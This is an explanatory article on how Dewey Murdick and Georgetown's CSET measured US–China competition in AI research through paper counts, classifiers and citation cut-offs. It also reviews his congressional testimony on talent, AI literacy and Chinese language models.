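# Dewey Murdick on measuring US–China competition in AI research and technology

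## Who is Dewey Murdick, and what data did he use to compare the United States and China?

Dewey Murdick is a data scientist who led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, until September 2025. CSET opened in 2019 and studies how progress in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology affects security. Much of its work compares the United States with China. For AI research, it does this mostly by counting how many scholarly papers each country publishes and how often other researchers cite them. Murdick built the team that did the counting and co-wrote an early CSET study of how easily such counts change with the method used.

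His own work on the subject is limited to that 2020 study, its technical companion, some testimony to Congress and a few later pieces. Many of the figures that circulate as "CSET data" come from work his colleagues published while he was in charge.

Murdick holds a doctorate in engineering physics from the University of Virginia. According to CSET's biography of him, *Dewey Murdick*, he co-founded an office in "anticipatory intelligence" at IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. At the Department of Homeland Security, he was chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist, and oversaw the department's research portfolio. He then became director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, where he led work on metrics and machine learning for products that scientists use.

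Murdick joined CSET as its founding director of data science. In Georgetown University's *Redefining Learning for the AI Age*, the provost's office credits him with founding the centre's data analytic capabilities and says he later led about 60 faculty and staff as executive director. He first held the top job on an interim basis and, according to CSET, led the organisation for nearly five years. Helen Toner, who had helped found the centre, succeeded him as interim director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's announcement. Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice and senior fellow, and now works on how students and teachers use AI.

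### How a paper becomes a data point

Suppose two researchers at a university in Beijing and one at a university in California publish a paper on recognising faces in video. To include it in a comparison of the two countries, an analyst has to find it in a database, classify it as AI research, and decide whether to credit China, the United States, or both. If the comparison concerns influence, the analyst also has to count the paper's citations.

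Bibliographic databases store a record for each paper, usually with the title, abstract, authors, institutions and references, but no database includes every paper. For *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) therefore combined Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. Microsoft's database held 90 percent of the AI papers in the combined set, and the other two added about 171,000 that it lacked. To avoid counting a paper more than once, the team treated two records as the same paper when they agreed on at least three of six fields: title, abstract, year, authors' last names, references and digital identifier.

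Murdick and his co-authors identified AI papers by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to decide whether a new item belongs to a category, rather than by searching for keywords. Their labels came from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Authors on arXiv tag their own papers by subject and moderators check the tags, so the tags reflect what working researchers regard as AI. The team used these examples with SciBERT, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on scientific text. They then ran the classifier over a combined collection of about 35 million papers. The face-recognition paper gets the AI label if the classifier predicts that it would carry an AI tag on arXiv.

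The team scored the labels using F1, which combines precision (P), the share of papers labelled as AI that really are about AI, and recall (R), the share of real AI papers that receive the label. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a method cannot score well by labelling everything or almost nothing. From 2010 onwards, the classifier's F1 was on average 68 percent higher than that of the other methods. However, the classifier had an advantage because it was both trained and tested on arXiv papers with the same kind of tag. CSET's later evaluation, *Identifying AI Research*, partly addresses this concern. In that evaluation, the other methods also missed more papers from important AI conferences than the classifier did, and CSET recommended the arXiv-trained classifier for papers in English.

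CSET's public data now assign a paper to a country based on the institution it lists for each author, regardless of nationality. *Country AI Activity Metrics* sets out this rule. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data tools. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American count. If she later moves to Tsinghua University in Beijing, her new papers count for China, but her earlier ones still count for the United States.

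Joint papers are harder, and there are three common ways to handle them:

- Full counting gives each country one whole paper when any of the authors works at an institution there.
- Fractional counting divides one paper among countries in proportion to their authors.
- Exclusive counting includes only papers whose authors all fall on one side of the comparison.

Under full counting, the face-recognition paper adds one to China's total and one to the United States' total. Under fractional counting, it adds two-thirds to China's total and one-third to the United States' total. Under exclusive counting, it adds nothing to either total.

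CSET usually uses full counting, which gives each country with an author on a paper credit for the whole paper. In a post on best practices for studying national competition through research output, CSET explained that it does this because nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. National totals therefore add up to more than the number of papers. The 2020 study instead used exclusive counting, which credited a paper to China, the United States or the European Union only if at least one author worked there and no author worked in either of the other two. Murdick and his co-authors thought this mattered little because only 4 percent of the AI papers had affiliations in more than one country. However, that figure covers all AI papers, while their comparison used only the most cited 1 percent, where the share of joint papers could well be different. Because the counting methods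 differ, a national share from the 2020 study does not measure the same thing as a national total from CSET's later tools.

A raw count gives equal weight to a forgettable paper and one that changes the field, so Murdick and colleagues used citations. They reasoned that a paper's impact is how much it changes the direction of research, and that citations by other AI researchers roughly measure this. They ranked each year's papers by citations and kept the top 1 percent. Ranking within a year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

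A paper's citation count depends on the database. For 75 percent of the papers that appeared in both, Web of Science showed fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph. The team used the highest count available for each paper, assuming that the lower ones had missed some citations. The definition of "highly cited" also varies. The 2020 study used the top 1 percent, keeping all papers that tied at the cut-off, while CSET's later post on best practices used the top 10 percent. The team called the whole exercise a "simple, imperfect approximation of national competition".

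### The merged corpus and Chinese-language papers

CSET went on to combine more databases into what it calls its merged corpus, a single collection of scholarly papers with duplicates removed. It kept the three sources from the 2020 study and added arXiv, Papers With Code (a free platform for machine-learning papers and related resources) and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese-language scholarship. By May 2022 the six sources supplied more than 270 million documents, according to the methodology page of CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*.

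CNKI is the most important addition for comparisons with China because the other five sources are predominantly in English. Those sources may miss researchers in China who publish in Chinese-language journals, but they cover American researchers well because Americans almost always publish in English. Without CNKI, an analyst would be comparing part of China's output with nearly all of America's. Adding it raises the Chinese total and should leave the American one nearly unchanged. In the data brief *Counting AI Research*, CSET explained that it had deliberately included CNKI, warned that its counts could differ from other people's as a result, and presented publication trends with and without the Chinese source. The brief counted papers, not citations, so it is evidence of how much AI research China produces but hardly any evidence of how influential that research is.

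The classifier worked only on English text, so CSET looked for AI papers in Chinese by matching a list of hand-picked key phrases, the kind of method that the classifier was meant to improve on. *Identifying AI Research* did not test how well Chinese keyword searches perform on Chinese papers. CSET's counts of Chinese-language AI research were therefore less well supported than its counts in English, even when the corpus covered China best.

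For the 2020 study, Murdick and his co-authors analysed English-language papers from 2010 to 2019 and used none of this Chinese-language material. "China" in their results therefore means papers in English by people at Chinese institutions. Using only English-language papers is reasonable for a study of the most cited work, but it doesn't cover all Chinese AI research.

The corpus has changed considerably since 2022. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus now lists The Lens, arXiv, Papers With Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as sources, but no longer CNKI. Earlier versions covered China-based journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to those sources. ETO advises particular caution with any figure on Chinese authors or institutions. Microsoft Academic Graph closed in 2021. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping Web of Science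 in 2025 removed about 7 percent of the publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields. In the same update, ETO corrected many authors' affiliations, and some countries' paper counts fell.

The corpus now holds more than 280 million papers, slightly more than in 2022, but it covers less of what China publishes. Anything that reuses CSET's counts has the same gap. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a widely accessible version of those counts, includes only papers with an English title or abstract. Because CSET's 2022 and 2026 figures for China draw on different bodies of literature, some of any apparent change between them will come from the change in sources.

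### The Map of Science and the Country Activity Tracker

CSET turned the corpus into two free public tools while Murdick was director. Both are CSET's work rather than his own. ETO's credits for the Country Activity Tracker, for instance, list Husanjot Chahal, Sara Abdulla, Jennifer Melot and others, but not Murdick.

The Map of Science, which CSET launched in October 2021, shows what researchers are working on. It sorts papers into clusters, which were originally groups of papers that cited one another heavily. This method sometimes grouped unrelated subjects because a paper on one topic cited a paper on another. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes a new method that also requires similar wording in titles and abstracts. The map now has nearly 92,000 clusters, some as specific as machine-learning models that predict air quality.

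Each cluster is a dot. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Map, the dot's colour shows the cluster's main discipline and its size reflects how many papers the cluster gained in the past five years. Dots are closer together when their papers cite each other more and have more similar wording. A user interested in the two countries can filter for AI, which leaves the clusters where at least 10 percent of recent papers are about AI. Opening a cluster shows its leading institutions, their countries, and how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together. The Map also forecasts which clusters will grow by 8 percent or more a year over the next three years. However, it is a snapshot and cannot show how the balance between countries within a field has shifted.

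The Country Activity Tracker, first released in August 2022, covers only AI. It reports each country's research, patents and private investment by year. Users can compare the United States and China, narrow the data to a subfield such as computer vision, or see how often researchers from the two countries publish together.

The Tracker assigns each patent to the country where the inventor first filed it, as a proxy for where the inventor is based. Its investment data cover only privately held companies. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Tracker, this excludes all investment in publicly traded firms, including "Big Tech". That is a serious omission in a comparison of the United States and China, since companies such as Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent pay for a large part of AI development. The research counts also lag, and ETO warns that the latest two years of the corpus may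 be materially incomplete.

### Murdick's writings and statements on the subject

In the list below, "sole" means Murdick wrote or said the item himself, "joint" means he wrote it with others, and "institutional" means CSET colleagues produced it while he was at the centre.

- February 2020, joint: *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, with James Dunham and Jennifer Melot, the technical paper on the classifier.
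- June 2020, joint: *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, with the same co-authors.
- September 2020, joint: *Patents and Artificial Intelligence: A Primer*, with Patrick Thomas of the patent-analysis firm 1790 Analytics.
- October 2021, institutional: the Map of Science.
- December 2021, institutional: *Measuring AI Development*, by Jack Clark, Kyle Miller and Rebecca Gelles, a method for tracking AI topics that uses the Map.
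- 2022, sole: testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on China's economic and technological plans, including its move towards self-sufficiency.
- August 2022, institutional: the Country Activity Tracker.
- June 2023, joint: *The Policy Playbook*, a brief on the tensions between the goals of technology and national security policy.
- June 2023, sole: testimony to the House Science Committee on supporting American AI innovation and keeping authoritarian governments from overtaking it.
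- September 2023, sole: testimony to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging technologies and national security.
- 2023, institutional: CSET's post on best practices for comparing countries by research output.

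## Why can a count of papers not settle which country leads in AI?

Which country leads in a count of papers depends on what the analyst accepts as AI research, which database she searches, how she credits joint papers and how highly cited a paper must be to count. Murdick and colleagues made this argument in June 2020 in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, with competition between the United States, China and the European Union as their example. They recommended that policy advisers and agencies check how much their conclusions depend on the definition of AI used.

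### Defining AI by example

Written definitions of AI go out of date quickly, and specialists disagree about where the field ends. Even an agreed definition is hard to apply to millions of papers without examples of what falls inside and outside it. Murdick and his co-authors proposed three principles for deciding whether something counts as AI:

1. Use the judgements of a large group of skilled practitioners, and update them regularly.
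2. Build the definition up from sub-areas, such as computer vision, that have active research communities.
3. Tie the definition to actual examples of AI papers and, eventually, of patents and products.

They tried to follow these principles with the arXiv classifier, since researchers continually tag new arXiv papers by sub-area. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) treated six arXiv subjects as AI: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. About 107,000 of the 1.06 million papers posted from 2010 to 2019 had at least one of these tags. The team trained the classifier on 80 percent of the arXiv papers and kept 10 percent for the final test.

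They ran two other methods on the same test. The first classified a paper as AI if its title or abstract contained any of 100 search terms. The second, a hybrid from the publisher Elsevier, used 797 keywords and a machine-learning model that weighted them. Elsevier had asked outside experts to settle the keywords, but the experts couldn't agree on a list.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
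| CSET keywords | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Elsevier hybrid | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SciBERT classifier | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The classifier's F1, for example, is 2 × 0.83 × 0.85 / (0.83 + 0.85), or 0.84. Most of its advantage over the keywords is in recall. The keywords missed more than half of the AI papers, while the classifier missed about one in seven.

The classifier's reported 68 percent improvement is the relative change in F1, meaning the difference between its score and the other method's, divided by the other method's score. The ten-year scores in the table give an improvement of 53 percent over the keywords and 42 percent over the hybrid. The published figure is higher because it averages an 88 percent gain for 2010–2014 with a 47 percent gain for 2015–2019. The team wrote its keyword list in 2019, and the list worked less well the older the papers were. So 68 percent is reasonable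 for tracing a trend back to 2010, but it overstates the benefit for classifying recent papers.

All of these scores come from arXiv. Web of Science has no comparable tags, so the team could only check whether the classifier's labels there looked plausible. About one arXiv paper in ten is about AI, and the team assumed that the proportion in Web of Science is lower. When AI papers are rarer, false alarms make up more of the results. If one paper in twenty were about AI and the classifier made mistakes at the same rates as on arXiv, its precision would fall from 83 percent to about 70 percent. The real figure may be higher, since Web of Science includes papers in fields such as geology, which are easier to reject than papers on statistics.

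### When did China overtake the United States?

Murdick and colleagues looked for the year when China's share of the most cited 1 percent of papers first passed that of the United States or the European Union.

| Field | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

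An official who saw only the first row would conclude that China had overtaken the United States in AI and miss the American lead in language processing. The robotics date is the least certain, because it falls in the last year of the data and the technical paper's robotics classifier had an F1 of only 0.75, compared with 0.84 for vision and 0.86 for language.

The three methods of finding AI papers also selected very different sets. The classifier picked 1.73 million articles, the Elsevier hybrid 1.42 million and the keywords 1.08 million. All three picked the same 504,000 articles, or 18.8 percent of those picked by at least one method. Among the most cited 1 percent, the overlap rose to 32 percent. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory used another definition, and only 32 percent of its 2.69 million AI articles were also in the classifier's set.

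Low overlap between the papers each method selects is a reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how much the choice of method would shift the year China overtook the United States. Murdick and colleagues published crossover years only for the classifier, so readers can't check whether the keyword or hybrid method would have put China ahead earlier or later.

Switching between the databases Microsoft Academic Graph, Dimensions and Web of Science moved the crossover years by one to three years. Differences in citation counts are part of the reason. On average, the top 5 percent of papers had twice as many citations in Microsoft's database as in Dimensions, and four times as many as in Web of Science.

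### The Allen Institute's forecast of 2025

The Allen Institute for AI had reached a very different date a year earlier. In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, forecast that China would pass the United States in the top 1 percent of papers in 2025. Murdick and colleagues found that it had already happened in 2018. They offered three possible reasons for the gap:

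- **Definition of AI.** The Allen Institute used the "artificial intelligence" label in Microsoft Academic Graph. Only 29 percent of the papers overlapped with CSET's.
- **Country.** The Allen Institute guessed an institution's country from its name and web address. A site ending in .com or .edu counted as American, so a paper from Alibaba could count for the United States. CSET used recorded locations and reached a different answer for 10 percent of the papers.
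- **Citation ranking.** Unlike CSET, the Allen Institute took citations from a single database and had no explicit rule for ties at the cut-off.

Nobody reran the analysis changing one of these choices at a time, so we don't know which mattered most. Cady and Etzioni also got their 2025 date by extending a straight line through the previous five years, which makes the date uncertain. The extrapolation can't explain the whole disagreement, because both teams had data for 2018 and disagreed about who was ahead that year.

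China's growth in AI research has been uneven. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), at the research organisation RAND, found in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* that China's output grew more slowly once it had drawn level with America's. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, put China's share of AI papers at 28.7 percent in 2010 and 17.0 percent in 2015. The share then rose again, though extending the earlier decline in a straight line would have taken it to zero by about 2022.

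### How joint papers can change the leader

Suppose that 100 top papers come from American and Chinese institutions. Forty have only American authors, 38 have only Chinese authors, and 22 are joint. Each joint paper has five authors, four of them in China.

| Rule | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive counting | 40 | 38 | United States |
| Full counting | 62 | 60 | United States |
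| Fractional counting | 44.4 | 55.6 | China |

Under fractional counting, the United States gets 40 + 22 × 0.2 and China gets 38 + 22 × 0.8. The papers and authors are the same in all three rows.

With only two countries, switching between exclusive and full counting cannot change the leader, because joint papers add equally to both sides or to neither. In the example, the gap stays at two papers. Fractional counting can change the leader. If there are J joint papers and Americans make up a share s of their authors, the United States leads only when its advantage in single-country papers is greater than J(1 − 2s). In the example, that threshold is 13.2 papers and the actual advantage is two, so the United States loses its lead. It would keep the lead only if Americans made up more than about 45 percent of the authors on the joint papers.

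The 2020 study also left out papers that Americans wrote with Europeans. If Americans write more of their top papers with Europeans than Chinese researchers do, exclusive counting lowers the American total more than the Chinese total and makes China overtake the United States earlier in the count. Murdick and colleagues didn't test this for the top 1 percent.

### How the citation cut-off changes the date

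Murdick and colleagues tried several citation cut-offs before choosing the most-cited 1 percent of papers, a choice they called "somewhat arbitrary". They noted that looser cut-offs generally gave China a larger share. Cady and Etzioni's dates fit this pattern. They found that China passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006, and forecast that it would do so in the most-cited half in 2019, the top 10 percent in 2020 and the top 1 percent in 2025.

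China was thus strongest in the overall volume of papers. Incentives may partly explain this. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cautions that the Chinese system rewards researchers for how much they publish, and that this has produced many poor papers and some fraudulent ones.

In January 2022, Murdick's CSET colleagues Ashwin Acharya and Brian Dunn published a brief on high-impact research that used a different cut-off, the top 5 percent of papers. China produced half as many of these papers as the United States in 2010 and an equal number in 2019. At 13 leading AI conferences, however, the United States still led in 2019, with 51 percent of papers to China's 31 percent. China's top papers were concentrated in computer vision and its uses in surveillance and industry, while America's were mostly about new deep-learning algorithms and AI ethics and safety.

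CSET's 2023 article on best practices used the top 10 percent of papers and found China ahead from 2016. ETO's *The state of global AI research* also used CSET data and the same cut-off, but found the United States ahead for 2017–2022 as a whole, with authors on 36 percent of the top papers against China's 31 percent. ETO included only papers with an English title or abstract and ranked AI papers against one another within each year, while the 2023 article drew on a corpus that included Chinese-language papers. These differences may explain the contradiction, but CSET hasn't shown that they do. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports another analysis, in which China passed the United States in the top 10 percent in 2019.

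| Analysis | Papers | When China matched or passed the US |
|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 1 percent | 2025 (forecast) |
| Murdick and colleagues | Top 1 percent | 2018 |
| CSET, high-impact brief | Top 5 percent | 2019 |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 10 percent | 2020 (forecast) |
| KrASIA | Top 10 percent | 2019 |
| CSET, best practices | Top 10 percent | 2016 |
| ETO | Top 10 percent | US still ahead for 2017–2022 |

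In CSET's own studies, China reached the top 1 percent milestone before the top 5 percent one. The cut-off alone would have produced the opposite order, which suggests that the other choices can matter more.

The 2023 article also compared CSET's results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that ranks countries in critical technologies. Both used the top 10 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET found that the United States had more of these papers in machine learning, while ASPI found that China had more. In language processing, CSET put the United States ahead, while ASPI found the two countries about level.

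The CSET and ASPI analyses differed in four ways. CSET used its merged corpus, assigned papers to subjects automatically and used full counting. ASPI used Web of Science, searched for keywords and used fractional counting. They also ranked citations against different sets of papers. Fractional counting could have favoured China here, as in the invented example, but nobody can say how much it contributed because of the other three differences.

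### What the 2020 method leaves out

Murdick and his co-authors acknowledged some of the method's weaknesses more fully than others.

They stated that they used only English-language papers, but they didn't estimate how this affected the result. CSET later found in *Counting AI Research* that China's lead in total output was greater than many English-language sources suggest. The effect on the top 1 percent is harder to guess, because papers in Chinese have fewer potential readers abroad to cite them.

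Murdick and his coauthors were most open about relying on arXiv. They accepted that people could dispute which experts the classifier should learn from, and in the technical paper they warned of overfitting to arXiv and of gaps in subjects such as agriculture and medicine. They didn't discuss which countries arXiv papers come from. CSET later found that 25 percent of arXiv papers had an American affiliation and 9 percent a Chinese one, compared with 13 percent and 39 percent in the merged corpus. The classifier was therefore trained on a collection in which Chinese institutions are underrepresented. That could lead it to miss Chinese work on topics that arXiv users seldom write about, although no one has measured this.

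Their only concession about citations was that researchers cite one another for complex reasons. They didn't check whether researchers favour work from their own country, which Cady and Etzioni had listed as a question for future study. Acharya and Dunn found that highly cited Chinese papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside China, so about 65 percent came from inside. That is more than we'd expect if nationality made no difference, since Chinese institutions appear on roughly 40 percent of AI papers in CSET's corpus. Shared topics and language could explain some of the excess. Still, a country with a large and growing research community can raise its own citation counts, so a ranking by citations will partly reflect the size of that community.

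Unpublished research is probably the most serious omission. The 2020 study didn't discuss company secrets or military work. CSET did in its 2023 article, where it warned that papers are an especially poor guide in fields dominated by companies or armed forces. The problem has grown since then. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, even though companies now build over 90 percent of notable AI models. If American companies have stopped publishing their best work, America's share of top papers will fall even where its research is as strong as before.

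### Is China's lead now too large for method to reverse?

China almost certainly publishes more AI papers than the United States. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, of which 17.8 percent came from China and 7.3 percent from the United States. The count covers only English-language papers, which should if anything understate China's lead. The main uncertainty is that 39.3 percent of the papers have no known country. The United States would have to lead China by about 27 percentage points among those papers to close the gap, whereas China leads by 17 points among papers with a known country.

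Digital Science, the company that runs Dimensions, reached a similar result in a July 2025 report by its chief executive, Daniel Hook. The report counted about 60,000 AI papers in 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford's total for that year. According to Ellis's summary, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), China published as many papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. In Stanford's figures, too, China's share almost equals the combined share of the United States and Europe. Hung used fractional counting and put China at 35.9 percent in 2025, three times the American share, though the data for that year are provisional.

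Changing the definition of AI doesn't put the United States ahead either. In 2023, CSET tested four ways of finding AI papers. Of the five million papers that at least one method found, only 12 percent were found by all four. China's share ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the method, while the American share was always 13 or 14 percent.

China now also leads on broad measures of citations, but the size of its lead depends on the source. Stanford HAI gives China 20.6 percent of AI citations in 2024 and the United States 12.6 percent, while Digital Science gives China more than 40 percent. Hung puts China's share of high-impact papers at about 48 percent and America's at 13 or 14 percent. ETO's contrary result covers an earlier period, and I expect the same method would put China ahead, or nearly ahead, on papers from 2024.

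Even among the most cited papers, the leader can depend on how papers are counted. Stanford HAI found American authors on 46 of the 100 most cited papers of 2024 and Chinese authors on 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. It lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the 2024 papers, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese. If at least six of those 15 papers have no author in mainland China, Cady and Etzioni's rule would put China ahead.

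## What does Murdick think makes a country competitive in AI?

At a House Science Committee hearing on 22 June 2023, Representative Brian Babin of Texas said that Chinese universities were publishing many more papers than American ones and receiving nearly the same share of citations. He asked Murdick how concerned he was about China's progress and what could be done about it. Murdick's answer is in the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

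Murdick said research is easy to count, but patents, investment, talent and job postings also matter. A country's size matters too. In 2021 China had about 4.25 times as many people as the United States, so he expected it to win on quantity.

Murdick had followed China for well over 15 years and had long expected it to become a "peer innovator", his term for a rival that can invent at a comparable level and adapt to what the United States does. (The transcript has "pure innovator" here, a slip for the term he used in his opening statement.) He had told the committee earlier that morning that a peer innovator is "never far ahead and never far behind either".

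Murdick compared the rivalry between the United States and China to grappling. A wrestler doesn't panic when an opponent gets an arm on his shoulder, because he knows how to respond and expects the opponent to respond in turn. Murdick thought the United States and its allies would be grappling with China in this way for the foreseeable future, so he was "not going to freak out about them having a larger number". For the same reason, he wanted Congress to monitor the effects of its policies.

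The comparison assumes that neither side can gain a lead that the other can't reverse. But the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, had opened the hearing by saying that whoever leads in commercial and military uses of AI will have a "decisive advantage". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is closer to Murdick's view, noting that the most-used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. However, this only shows that no single company stayed on top, and a country could still pull ahead even if the leading company kept changing.

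Murdick also told the committee that China is "not 10 feet tall", arguing that fear of China should not stop Congress from overseeing the AI industry. Murdick (2023) added in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* that China tends to overestimate American capabilities too.

### Does population explain China's numbers?

According to a footnote in the written testimony, China produced 1.6 million undergraduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2019, and the United States produced 412,000. That ratio of 3.9 to 1 is lower than the population ratio of 4.25 to 1. China therefore had about 9 percent fewer STEM graduates per head, and its larger population is enough to explain the whole gap.

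One objection to per-capita measures is that national power may depend on totals. Switzerland does a lot of research per person, but Congress isn't worried about competing with it in AI. A country with 1.6 million new STEM graduates can staff more laboratories, factories and military programmes than one with 412,000, regardless of population.

Murdick himself relied on totals at the same hearing. He told Representative Haley Stevens that the United States and its allies are together stronger than China in research output, talent, companies and investment. If combined totals are a fair way to judge the allies' strength, China's totals matter too. His point about population is a good reason not to infer from a large count that China has the better research system, but a poor reason to ignore the count.

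### Talent first, then a balanced portfolio

Murdick put people at the top of his list. He wrote that their importance had been CSET's "top, most consistent finding" since 2019. He was summarising the centre's work, most of which his colleagues did.

He meant more than researchers with doctorates. One of the first uses of language models he heard about was by the owner of a landscaping business, who had trouble writing and used a model to draft proposals for customers. AI work also requires software engineers, salespeople and product managers, who help turn technical ideas into things people can use. Murdick therefore wanted a larger role for community colleges, more short certifications, and federal hiring rules that give credit for them.

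Murdick listed algorithms, computing power and data after talent. Since it is hard to predict where the next innovation will come from, he thought it wise to invest in all of them. He told Babin that the mix should look like a "balanced portfolio".

This is sensible advice against relying only on chips, but it doesn't tell Congress how to divide its spending. Another witness, the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi, said that the most advanced models cost over $100 million to train and that researchers and start-ups couldn't get enough computing power. If computing power is the main bottleneck, an extra dollar spent on it may do more than one spent on training people.

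Brookings, an American think tank, describes Chinese labs as short of computing power but able to develop "world-class foundation models". They have done so partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but Brookings thinks distillation doesn't fully explain their progress. Skilled people and better algorithms can apparently make up for some of the missing chips, as Murdick's ranking would suggest. But distillation requires somebody else to have built the stronger model, so the Chinese labs' success doesn't show that talent could replace computing power everywhere.

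### Keeping foreign graduates

Representative Deborah Ross cited a CSET report finding that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes in the United States came from abroad. Many want to stay, she said, but immigration law prevents them. Murdick agreed that they want to stay, citing CSET surveys, and called many of the obstacles bureaucratic. He admired Canada, which he said lets a skilled immigrant's whole family start work on the day the immigrant is approved.

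Murdick asked Congress for a targeted immigration programme for highly skilled people. Training an AI engineer takes years, but changing visa rules could help right away. Immigration is also the best way to offset China's larger population, because a country that attracts talent from everywhere isn't limited to its own graduates.

### AI literacy and learning from failures

Murdick also wanted the public to understand AI. People can lose out by trusting a system when they shouldn't, as when a driver follows GPS directions into a lake, or by refusing to trust one that would make them far more productive. He compared the remedy to the way firefighters and soldiers train together until they know what a teammate will do. He told the committee that AI literacy mattered for competitiveness, but even more for democracy, because citizens can't debate a technology they don't understand.

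The economic part of this argument assumes that a country benefits from using AI widely, not only from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and national power, gave some support for this in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023). He argued that a country's capacity to spread technology can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity to innovate can. The path from a new invention to higher productivity is long and uncertain, and rich countries get much of their productivity growth from knowledge that originated abroad.

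Murdick developed the idea with Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that helps organisations govern AI. In an April 2025 opinion piece for Fortune, *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, they named two weaknesses in America's position (Murdick and Vogel, 2025). Few people understood AI, and the country had no systematic way to learn from AI failures. By their figures, only 30 percent of American adults understood how AI appears in everyday life. They called for a national AI literacy initiative and a system for reporting AI incidents.

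The reporting system would borrow from aviation:

- Companies would have to report high-risk incidents.
- They could report other incidents voluntarily and in confidence, without fear of punishment.
- AI systems would have something like a flight recorder, which captures what happened when things go wrong.
- Legal protection and tax incentives could encourage companies to take part.

Murdick and Vogel thought this would make the United States more competitive as well as safer. A company that learns from its rivals' failures avoids repeating them, and customers are more willing to use products they trust. But they said aviation took half a century to build its safety system. Their claim about competitiveness is also still a prediction, because they gave no evidence that countries with better literacy or incident reporting have gained more from AI.

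### What did Murdick get wrong about Chinese language models?

Murdick thought China wanted different things from AI. In 2023 he named two technical priorities: mass surveillance, and command and control of the armed forces. He warned that this was "perhaps overly" simplified, and it was, because it left out ordinary industry. In a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen find that China's priority has been to deploy AI across the physical economy, including factories, robotics and logistics.

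His judgement on large language models has proved less accurate. He wrote that deploying them "doesn't appear to be a high priority" for China, because the Communist Party feared tools that could generate politically sensitive text. He told Lucas that a chatbot might bring up Tiananmen Square or associate Xi Jinping with Winnie the Pooh.

Nineteen months later the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that rivalled the best American ones. Williams (2025) wrote in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American leadership in AI "collapsed" with the announcement. In April 2026, according to the Asia Society, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. OpenRouter lets developers choose between many companies' models, so its rankings favour cheap ones and leave out most people who just use a chatbot. Still, by December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone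 can download and run, were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American models.

Murdick was right that the Party worried about control, but he inferred too much from that. Censorship can restrict a chatbot without ruining it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found a trade-off between controlling content and answering open-ended questions well, but on questions that didn't trigger censorship, the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT. A developer in Brazil who wants cheap code therefore has little reason to avoid these models because of how they answer questions about Tiananmen.

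A government that wants control may also have a reason to build the technology itself. In April 2023, two months before Murdick testified, a Politburo meeting under Xi stressed the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The consultancy Sinolytics reports that this was the first time it had done so, although the central government had not formally made AGI a policy goal. In October 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) described AGI as a top priority for the Party, partly because success would tie such models to the Party's system of government. AGI need not mean language models, but these reports make it hard to argue that fear of losing control was keeping Beijing away from general-purpose AI.

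Murdick also paid too little attention to companies. He inferred what China would do from what its leaders seemed to want, but the start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu didn't need Beijing to make chatbots its first priority. Their chief executives have said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, according to the journal American Affairs.

Patenting, one of Murdick's own indicators, would have been a useful warning. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that Chinese patenting in natural language processing was limited before 2020 and then accelerated sharply. Their data run to 2023, so Murdick couldn't have seen the full trend when he testified, but it had already begun.

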